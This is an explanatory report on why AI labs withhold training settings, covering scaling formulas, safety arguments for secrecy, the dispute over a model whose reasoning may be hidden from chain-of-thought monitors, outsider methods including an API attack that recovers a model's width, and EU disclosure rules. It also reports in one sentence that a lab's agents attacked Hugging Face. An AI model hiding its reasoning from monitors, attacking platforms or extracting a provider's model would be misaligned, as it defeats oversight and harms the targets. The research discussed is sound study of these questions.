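The formulas differ most in how they change the learning rate as the amount of training text grows. When the text doubles, Step Law raises the rate by 24%, while the formula from Zhou and colleagues lowers it by 22%. Batch size probably explains much of this difference. Li and colleagues let the batch grow with the text, which favours a higher rate, while Zhou and colleagues kept it at 4 million tokens. Adjusting for batch size with the square-root rule would cancel nearly all of Step Law's increase but would not turn it into a decrease. Zhou and colleagues also used a different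 schedule, holding the learning rate constant for most of the run. A developer who applied either formula under the other's conditions could set the learning rate considerably too high or too low.

Researchers also disagree about batch size. Kim and colleagues noted that some formulas tie the best batch size to total compute and others only to the amount of text. They avoided the question by choosing the batch size that made the fullest use of their chips.

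Weight decay doesn't transfer under the original rules in *Tensor Programs V*, because the right amount depends on the data as well as the model. The best spread of initial weights changed with depth, and transfer across depth failed altogether for one common arrangement of layers. The proxy model also needs a width of at least about 256 and at least 5,000 training steps. Later researchers have proposed fixes for depth and weight decay, but each adds conditions that a developer has to check.

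### What a rival would still lack

These studies make it unlikely that knowing any single learning rate would help a well-funded competitor much. If a company can find a usable rate with between 1% and 7% of the compute for a run, learning a rival's rate can save it at most about that much. Researchers have measured the compute these searches use, but they have measured how close the results come to the best possible rate only for small models, since nobody can afford a full sweep on a very large one. A rival's rate could also be useful as a check, because a badly chosen rate that ruined a large run would waste far more compute than the search uses.

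A competitor might find that another lab's settings don't suit its own model. Good evidence shows that architecture, optimiser, schedule and batch size matter, because the best learning rate changed with each of them. The evidence suggests that training data matters little, at least for learning rate and batch size, since Step Law worked about equally well on very different mixtures of text. Hardware mainly affects the choice of batch size. Kakao chose its batch size to suit its own chips, so a company with a different cluster would learn little from copying it.

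Knowing which methods work at scale is probably more valuable, because small experiments don't always show which ones do. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, studied this at Nvidia with models of up to 72 billion weights. Models trained with AdamW learned less from each token when the batch became very large, while Muon and another optimiser, SOAP, kept working well with batches of up to 100 million tokens. But the standard version of SOAP became unstable at large batches, causing spikes in the loss that a team testing only small batches would have missed. The researchers traced the problem to running statistics that lagged behind the current gradients, and removed the spikes by updating these statistics at every step and estimating them differently.

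Even this knowledge doesn't apply everywhere. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with AdamW and a batch of 100.6 million tokens, so either it accepted some loss of efficiency or the limit depends on the model. Nvidia also published its findings and code, so some knowledge of what works at scale is already public. Its experiments measured the advantage of particular optimisers. The broader claim, that closed labs' methods are worth more to a rival than their settings, is an inference.

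Cottier guessed that access to GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months, compared with two weeks for the settings. He guessed that the code would have saved Meta only two weeks, because its engineers were more experienced. By the same reasoning, published settings should help a small team most, because it can't afford many trial runs, and a rival frontier lab least.

Secrecy may protect the most in reinforcement learning, but the evidence is thinnest there. The transfer rules and formulas above all concern pretraining, so a developer can't use them to design a reward or decide how many attempts to make at each task. Even with another lab's settings, a competitor would need its own tasks and grading models. None of these studies measured how much time or compute the settings would save.

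## What safety reasons are given for withholding them, and do they hold?

In its 2018 charter, five years before the GPT-4 report, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to make it publish less in the future. It didn't specify the concerns. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

Other writers have urged caution because published methods could help people misuse AI, speed up a race between developers, or reach hostile governments, and because researchers may need to practise restraint before their results become dangerous. These writers were mostly thinking of weights or new methods, so their arguments don't automatically apply to hyperparameters such as the learning rate or the number of layers.

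### Misuse

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. A publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. The attackers who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain only if an effective defence exists and people can adopt it easily.

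Announcing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Misuse of AI is harder to counter when it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch can't change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases. They did not conclude that researchers should stop publishing in those cases, because they had not considered the other benefits of open science.

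They also noted that a published scientific insight is most useful to strong teams that had nearly found it themselves, code to less skilled teams, and weights to people who can't afford to train a model.

A learning rate is of little use to a typical misuser. Somebody planning a fraud needs a working model, and can download the finished weights of DeepSeek's V4-Pro for free. Training such a model also takes data, engineers and a large cluster. If DeepSeek's chips ran as fast for V4-Pro as they did for V3, the main training run took about 8 million chip-hours. A government with its own cluster could use a published learning rate, but it could also find one itself, using published methods and a few percent of a run's compute. Those who could train a model but would struggle to find good settings themselves are mostly university groups, start-ups and smaller national AI programmes, which are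 not the main concern in debates about misuse.

Settings for later training could be more dangerous to publish than pretraining settings. Adapting an open-weight model takes far less compute than pretraining one, so a small group might be able to follow a tested recipe for making a model better at virology or at breaking into computers. The training tasks and the method of grading them would probably matter more than the learning rate. A lab could withhold that recipe and still publish its pretraining hyperparameters.

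### A faster race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness would bring competing developers closer together. If they all have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them. An essential safety mechanism might take six months to build and test, and a developer might be able to start only once the rest of its system works. A developer with a year's lead could do this and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind a less careful rival. A safety mechanism that makes the system slower creates the same problem. The more developers are near the front, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards.

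In its charter, OpenAI expressed a similar worry about a race in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

Bostrom also gave reasons for openness. He argued that developers get prompt, objective feedback on whether a system works but can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe, so outside criticism may help safety more than performance. He thought openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good" if it didn't reveal too much else. He considered early openness less risky because the information would probably have spread anyway before the final stage of the race. That is less reassuring now than it was in 2017, because the final stage may be closer. Mills (2026)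 reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might eventually see the company's GPT-6 Astra model as the start of AGI.

The argument that publication speeds up the race between labs is much weaker for ordinary settings than for new methods. If a rival's search for settings takes 7% as much compute as a three-month training run, publishing them would save the rival about six days on the same cluster. That would hardly affect a safety programme that needs six months. Publishing a finding like the Chinchilla rule has a larger effect, because it improves what every lab gets from its compute for years.

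A table of settings can also reveal a method. If a leading lab listed an unfamiliar optimiser, its rivals would learn that the optimiser works at full scale, which may be more useful to them than the learning rate. A lab worried about racing would have a reason to leave out the optimiser, but not the whole table.

Bostrom's argument also depends on how the leader uses its lead. Anthropic, for example, accepted a delay of more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft. Secrecy would not improve safety if a lab used its lead only to release stronger models sooner.

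### Hostile states

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the race argument to governments in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that American labs were failing to protect their "algorithmic secrets" (the technical breakthroughs needed for AGI) from China. He wrote that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making AI safe, but a lead of one or two months would leave none.

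Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms make training more efficient by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, each year. At that rate, a two-year lead is equivalent to having ten times as much compute, and a four-year lead to having a hundred times as much. He thought American labs could gain an advantage of this size if they protected their secrets. By comparison, he estimated that American controls on chip exports would raise China's computing costs perhaps threefold.

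Aschenbrenner's examples of secrets were new ways of using reinforcement learning and machine-made training data, which labs would need once they ran short of human text. Hyperparameters are worth far less. Saving 7% of a run's compute is like having 1.07 times as much compute, or about three weeks of progress at his rate.

The leading American labs stopped publishing most of their methods, but they haven't pulled years ahead. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was only three to six months behind the best models. Chinese researchers may have made the same discoveries independently, or learned from the outputs of American models. Secrets may also have leaked, as Aschenbrenner predicted. The gap between the models isn't enough to determine which of these mattered most.

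A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from a staff discussion forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Not publishing settings is a more reliable way to keep them from honest readers than from spies, so a lab worried about hostile states would also have to limit access among its own staff. Aschenbrenner thought that probably only dozens of people at a lab needed the key details of any one breakthrough, and that the lab should vet and monitor them closely.

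### Caution before it is needed

Aschenbrenner compared AI research to nuclear physics before the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing their work on fission in case it helped Nazi Germany. Niels Bohr replied that secrecy must never enter physics, and most physicists resisted Szilard's appeals at first.

In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and his result suggested that a reactor could use graphite. Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish it. German physicists made their own measurement, which misled them, and they relied on heavy water, which was much scarcer. This may be the best precedent for withholding a single number, but Fermi's number showed whether an entire approach would work, while a learning rate only adjusts an approach already known to work. Developers can also soon tell from the loss if they have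 chosen a bad learning rate.

The general argument for early caution is that nobody can take back a publication and scientists need time to accept new rules. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted norms that could adapt to more powerful AI. They also rejected the excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same result, and said researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" By that standard, a lab can't justify publishing a dangerous method just because DeepSeek might publish it first.

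OpenAI and Google stopped publishing their settings quickly, so labs hardly seem to need practice at keeping secrets. Useful practice would also include deciding what is dangerous, who may see it and when the restriction should end. OpenAI did some of this with the staged release of GPT-2. But it set no end date for its silence about GPT-4, which did little to help researchers distinguish dangerous details from harmless ones.

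### What secrecy costs safety research

Secrecy makes it harder for outside researchers to find out which training choices cause bad behaviour. If a model deceives its users, outsiders can measure the deception but can only guess at its cause, whereas the developer can train several versions with one setting changed and see which behaves better.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) shows what a developer can learn this way. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. The paper assesses how easily people can monitor this reasoning indirectly, by measuring how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how far it can control what it writes. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without writing. Some changes to the architecture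 also improved this unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase models' control over what they wrote.

The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor as labs scale them up, though they called both measures imperfect. OpenAI published these findings in general terms, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison on its closed models because they don't have the early versions or know how each was trained.

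Fully open projects such as Olmo and Marin partly fill the gap, since anyone with enough chips can change one of their settings and repeat the run. They are less useful for studying behaviour that appears only in the most capable models.

Secrecy also makes it harder to check a company's claims. David Robusto compared seven models and gave the six closed ones between 19 and 63 points out of 100 for overall transparency, according to a summary in ARI's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*. The best of these, Google's Gemini 1.5, earned only two of four points for technical details, and the other five averaged less than one. When Anthropic released a much improved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it did not explain why the new version was better.

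Robusto's argument that this secrecy makes meaningful oversight impossible is too strong. Outsiders can test how a model behaves without knowing its learning rate, and OpenAI's publication of GPT-3's learning rate did not show that GPT-3 was safe. His argument is more convincing for claims about causes. If a company says that a new training method made its model more honest, outsiders cannot confirm this without knowing what else changed.

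Secrecy also concentrates knowledge in a few companies. Bostrom expected complete secrecy to favour large groups, because each group would have to make every discovery itself, so a lab twice as large would have more than twice the chance of winning the race. Aschenbrenner, who favoured secrecy, observed that nearly all progress on frontier algorithms already happened inside the labs. The people who know most about how the strongest models are trained therefore tend to work for the companies that sell them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that openness improves security, but they valued it because it lets outsiders see what labs are working on and hold them to account.

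Publishing only learning rates and batch sizes would do little to solve these problems. Outsiders would learn more about a model's behaviour from the design of its rewards, the share of model-generated text in its training data, or unusual features of its architecture.

### The dispute over Astra

In September 2026 researchers argued publicly about an architectural feature of this kind. On 1 September, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that an undisclosed technique had improved the model but would make less of its thinking visible. According to the article's anonymous source, the technique was recurrent depth, in which a model passes its calculations through some of the same layers repeatedly. This lets the model do more computation before it produces any text. The number of repetitions would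 be an architecture hyperparameter, like the number of layers.

The reported benefit was commercial. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, explains that the method can reduce the computing power needed to answer each prompt, at a time when many businesses were complaining about the cost of AI. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

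Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring. He and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique so that the model's reasoning remained readable. As evidence, he wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that OpenAI, when asked for more detail, only referred back to his post. OpenAI had never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders couldn't turn the comparison into a number of layers or steps.

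The public accounts also conflict. Mills reports that OpenAI disputed The Information's story and said Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but not by design. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using the technique. Without the architecture, outside researchers could not determine what OpenAI had changed or how much the change had contributed.

Pachocki had himself co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025), which recommended that frontier developers consider how their choices affect monitoring. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) writes that the paper also recommended that developers evaluate and report those effects. She adds that under the European Union's code of practice, the report goes to the EU's AI Office, so the public may never see it.

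Several experts told Kahn that their main fear about Astra was that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. A full technical description might have helped those companies do so, which complicates the case for publishing everything. But OpenAI could have published tests of how much of Astra's reasoning remained visible, without explaining how to build the model. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) called for a similar compromise. It asks all frontier labs to publish, as OpenAI had already done, how their models' perplexity relates to the length of tasks those models can do without written reasoning. Labs could do this without disclosing a learning rate.

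### Safety or business?

A company may keep its settings secret to protect its profits or to prevent harm, so secrecy alone doesn't reveal the motive. The two motives can also be hard to separate inside a company, because a lab that considers itself more careful than its rivals can sincerely believe that its commercial lead makes the world safer.

Concern about misuse led OpenAI and Google to withhold model weights, but not training settings. OpenAI held back GPT-2's weights because of misuse but published most of its architecture. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the most important reason Google had not released its LaMDA chatbot model, yet Google was still publishing training settings for PaLM at the time. Companies stopped publishing settings when competition intensified, and Ilya Sutskever said competition was the main reason for withholding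 GPT-4's.

Changes in a company's stated mission are weaker evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rewrote its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings, removing the last references to safety in the 2025 form. OpenAI answered that the new wording served the same goal. The company still uses safety language elsewhere, and its study of chain-of-thought monitoring is the kind of safety research its charter promised to share.

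A lab guided only by safety would probably treat different parts of its recipe differently:

| Information | Likely effect of publishing it | What the lab would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a dangerous model | Gives misusers a working system | Withhold them and guard them closely |
| Recipe for training a dangerous skill | Helps small groups adapt open models | Withhold it |
| Method that makes training much cheaper | Speeds up rivals, including hostile states | Delay publication |
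| Learning rate and batch size | Saves other developers a little compute | Publish them, perhaps after a delay |
| Design choice that makes a model harder to monitor | Helps outsiders judge the risk but may spread the technique | Publish the measured effect and share the details privately |

Such a lab would also reconsider its secrets as they aged. GPT-4 is more than three and a half years old, and several open-weight developers have since published settings for larger training projects or stronger models. Releasing GPT-4's learning rate would now pose no obvious danger. OpenAI could still have commercial or legal reasons to withhold it, or might see no benefit in publishing it.

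For newer models, a lab could share sensitive settings with a few outside assessors under a confidentiality agreement. The assessors could then check whether a design choice had made a model less safe, with less risk of helping competitors than if the lab published the settings. Other researchers still could not repeat the work, so the lab would also need to publish enough general findings for them to test on open models.

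## What can outsiders work out when a lab says nothing?

Outsiders can roughly estimate a closed model's size and training compute, and in 2024 researchers measured the exact width of several OpenAI models. No public method recovers the learning rate, batch size or schedule of a large closed model. According to the newsletter article *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, Anthropic withheld the number of weights, the architecture and the training methods when it released Claude Opus 5 in 2026. Anyone could still look up the model's price, time its answers and ask it questions.

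### Size from price and speed

For each token a language model generates, the chips must read its active weights from memory, so a model with fewer active weights can run faster and more cheaply. In December 2024, Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, used this relationship to estimate the size of two closed models.

Erdil estimated GPT-4o's size from its speed and price. OpenAI was serving it at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charging $10 per million output tokens. The older GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil calculated how fast and cheaply scaled-down versions of GPT-4 would run on Nvidia's H200 chips, assuming each chip cost $3 an hour. At $10 per million tokens, a chip must produce 300,000 tokens an hour, or about 83 a second across all its users, to cover that cost. Allowing for a profit margin, Erdil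 judged that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, an eighth is 225 billion, which he rounded to 200 billion.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens per second, and cost $15 per million output tokens. A very efficient system might have run even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above its costs, which meant the model had to be considerably smaller than GPT-4. He also noticed that it hardly slowed down on passages of 100,000 tokens, and estimated that it had about 400 billion weights.

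He warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two. The profit margin is a guess, and a company that cuts prices to win customers will make its model look smaller than it is. OpenAI has never confirmed the 1.8 trillion figure for GPT-4, so any error in it carries over to the GPT-4o estimate. Price and speed mostly reflect the active weights rather than the total, so the method also assumes that both models use the same share of their weights for each token.

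### Size from obscure facts

Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated the size of closed models from the facts they have stored. Nobody can deduce when a minor museum was founded, so a model that gives the right year must have stored it. Earlier research suggests that each weight can hold about 2 to 4 bits of such knowledge. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, dropped the ambiguous ones, and tested 93 open-weight models of known size. Each tenfold increase in weights added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then used this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

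To test the method, Li predicted each open model's size from the other 92. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of them and within a factor of three for 86%. For closed models, the 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. Li estimated that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion weights, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and that Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion.

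Elon Musk has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 used a model of 3 trillion weights, which allows a rare check on Li's estimates. Those were 2.1 and 2.0 trillion respectively, about a third too low but well within the range.

The method can badly underestimate the size of a model that often refuses to answer, because a refusal earns no points. Li's estimates for Claude Opus fell from 1.3 trillion weights for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Anthropic probably hadn't shrunk the model that much. The later versions refused far more often, so Li treats these figures as lower limits.

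Li also found that a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge depends more on its total weights than on its active ones, so Li's method and Erdil's measure somewhat different things. GPT-4o's score of 65.4% corresponds to about 390 billion weights on Li's curve, nearly twice Erdil's estimate. GPT-4's score of 68.6% corresponds to about 625 billion, roughly a third of 1.8 trillion. By Li's measure, GPT-4o is more than half the size of GPT-4, whereas Erdil estimated an eighth. Both pairs of figures are just about compatible, given the errors that Erdil and Li reported.

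Errors this large make it hard to settle even simple questions, such as whether newer models are larger than GPT-4. Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of leading models would have more weights than GPT-4. Li's range for GPT-5 is 614 billion to 6.3 trillion weights, so GPT-5 could be smaller or larger than GPT-4.

### Training compute from chips, time and money

An outsider who knows what hardware a lab used can estimate training compute without knowing the model's size:

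training compute ≈ number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI puts it at around 30% to 50% for large runs. When a developer doesn't report it, Epoch uses a figure from comparable models. The peak speed depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers, so a wrong guess about the format can double or halve the result.

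Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days on one large run. Its evidence included satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. With 16-bit numbers and the usual utilisation, the low figures give about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the high ones about 7 × 10²⁶. At Epoch's rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would have cost $130 million to $1.2 billion. The true figures are unlikely to be at either extreme, since every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction.

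Outsiders can infer little about a single training run from a company's total spending. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At $2 per H100-hour, the run would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. The rest could have gone to other training runs, experiments or serving customers.

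When information about hardware is missing too, outsiders may have to estimate training compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI did this for Claude 3 Opus, and labels its estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP "low-precision". The method assumes that models with similar scores needed similar amounts of compute, which becomes less true as training methods improve.

### Width from the model's own outputs

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured an architecture hyperparameter directly, using only the API through which programmers send text to a model and receive its answers.

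In the last step of its calculation, a language model holds a list of h numbers, where h is its width. It multiplies this list by a fixed matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, which for GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens:

scores = W × list of h numbers

Every set of scores is therefore a mixture of the same h columns of W. If the width were 2, each set of 100,000 scores would be some amount of the first column plus some amount of the second, and two different sets would be enough to reconstruct any other. In general, at most h outputs can be independent, however many someone collects. Mathematicians call the number of independent outputs the rank.

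To find a model's width, h, the researchers sent it more than h random prompts and put the resulting scores in a table. They then calculated the table's singular values, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction. About h of these values are large, and the rest are close to zero, reflecting only rounding errors. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047. It was within one of the true width for five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively used only 757 dimensions.

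OpenAI's API did not return all the scores. It gave log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let users add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the model's own first choice. For each of the four, they could then calculate:

original score relative to first choice = its log-probability − first choice's log-probability − bias

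They repeated this until they had slightly more than h scores for each prompt, enough to find the rank. With more queries, they could also recover the matrix W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
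| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had permitted the tests and confirmed that all five widths were correct, but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests forbidding queries that use both the bias and the log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. A provider could also add artificial dimensions to the output. The researchers made GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 wide this way, so a width measured through an API today might be deliberately misleading.

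Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because corrupted outputs can only raise the measured width and widths are traditionally powers of two. The second reason is weak, since neither babbage-002's width (1,536) nor GPT-3's (12,288) is a power of two. They wanted providers to keep the API features, because customers could use them to detect unannounced changes to a model.

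A model's width doesn't determine its size, because the number of layers is still unknown. Each layer has roughly 12 × width² weights, or about 200 million at a width of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that the model they studied, which has that width, has about 7 billion active weights, because most known models of the same width have about that many. In mixture-of-experts models, the total can be far higher than the active count. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have the same width and number of layers, yet the largest has more than twice as many weights as the smallest. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack past the last layer, because the calculations before it are not linear.

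### Testing the estimates against Anthropic's figures

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he put most of the Claude models released that year below 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold in several AI laws. These included models that had advanced the state of the art, and some were well below the threshold. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic would lose some competitive advantage by disclosing this, but he considered the issue too important to keep the figure secret.

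Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed estimates of AI computing on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He later revised his assumptions in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The last two rows below follow from his figures and the formula C = 6ND.

| Claude Opus 4 models | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
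|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chip utilisation when serving users | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Active weights | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active weight | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Nesov could cut the compute estimate to a quarter and still explain the same prices by changing several unobservable assumptions together. An estimate that fits all the public evidence can therefore be wrong by a factor of four.

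McCandlish's statement sets only an upper limit, and it doesn't cover every model. Nesov thought Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably fell below 10²⁶ FLOP, but Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models might exceed it. If he is right about Opus, his earlier guess was at least three times too high. backslashN adds that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, in which case pretraining used even less.

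Anthropic had corrected an outsider before, in early 2025, when it contacted the business professor Ethan Mollick, who had written about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to a note by Mollick quoted by Willison (2025), the company told him that training the model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the two claims are consistent.

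Better algorithms are one likely reason for the overestimates. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithms had contributed so much to recent progress that total training compute had become a poor guide to a model's ability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If so, anyone who uses older models to infer compute from benchmark scores will tend to guess too high. Outsiders may also overestimate compute because they see large data centres and assume that a lab uses most of the chips for one training run.

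Outsiders can't verify McCandlish's figure, and Anthropic benefits from looking efficient. He also said he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently than its rivals, though he could not see their data, so estimates for OpenAI or Google may not be too high by the same amount. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. That count covers all developers, so the disclosure doesn't refute it.

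### Why the training settings stay hidden

An API gives access only to the finished model's answers. Even the downloadable weights of gpt-oss don't reveal its learning rate, and a user of a closed model has much less information. In principle, an outsider could train many models with different settings and see which one behaved most like the target, but that would require the lab's data and architecture, and enough money for many very large runs.

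An outsider can estimate what learning rate would have been sensible. But with the Step Law formula, a threefold error in the model's size changes the estimate by a factor of about 2.2, and the formula was far off for DeepSeek-V3 even with the right size. The estimate might help a competitor choose a starting point, but it isn't evidence of what a particular lab did.

Outsiders can learn some of what was in a model's training data by asking it questions. In February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly listed 19 challenge titles from the 2023 edition of Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university, so its training text very probably included pages about the contest. Outsiders can't work out the proportions of different sources this way, because a model might have learned a fact from one page repeated many times or from many pages that each appeared once.

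Outsiders can also get some idea of how models are related. Li compared models' wrong answers to obscure questions, since two models that give the same made-up answer often share weights. By this test, OpenAI substantially retrained the model for each release from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but the test doesn't show how. The settings for reinforcement learning are equally hard to recover. If a new version writes better code, the lab may have allowed more attempts at each task or found better tasks, and the answers alone don't show which.

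## What must labs disclose by law, and to whom?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States or China requires a company to publish its learning rate or batch size. EU officials can ask a company to describe how it trained a model, but they must keep the description confidential. California and New York require the largest developers to publish their safety policies. China's newest proposal concerns what Chinese companies may send abroad.

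### The EU's documentation rules

Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A company that puts such a model on the European market must write technical documentation about it, give some information to other companies that build products on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The technical documentation is the part that might include hyperparameters. According to Annex XI of the EU AI Act, it has to cover:

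- the architecture and the number of weights
- the training methods and key design choices, with the reasons for them
- the goal that training is meant to achieve, and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable"
- the source, amount and selection of the training data
- the training compute, the training time and "other relevant details related to the training"
- the energy used

The annex doesn't mention learning rates or batch sizes, and companies have to provide the information it lists only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A lawyer could still argue that the list includes the learning rate, which is a design choice about training, and "parameters" might mean settings as well as weights.

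Independent experts drafted the EU's voluntary Code of Practice in 2025 to help companies comply. Its *Model Documentation Form* recommends about 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for key choices. The form's sample answer names the Adam optimiser and gives the number of passes over the data, but omits the learning rate, batch size and schedule. All of GPT-3's published settings would fit in 400 words, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission. A company that matched the sample's level of detail would reveal less about optimisation than OpenAI did in 2020.

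How exact the figures have to be depends on who receives them. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gets the most precise ones:

| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total weights | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
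| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training time | Days and chip-days | A range | No |
| Training process and reasons for choices | Yes | Yes | No |

The highest range for total parameters is "more than 1 trillion", so a national authority would see the same answer for Kimi K2 as for K3, which is nearly three times as large. The ranges are also less precise than Annex XII of the EU AI Act, which lists the number of parameters among the facts that companies building on a model should receive.

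The form has no entry for the number of weights a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token, but the AI Office could estimate that number from the compute and the amount of training data.

A company doesn't have to send the AI Office this documentation unless the office asks for it. Under the EU Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, the office must state its legal basis and request only the items it strictly needs. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. Companies keep each version for ten years after the model goes on the market, and the code only encourages them to consider publishing some of it. OpenAI could therefore write down why it made its main training choices for a model and never show the explanation to anyone outside the company if nobody asked.

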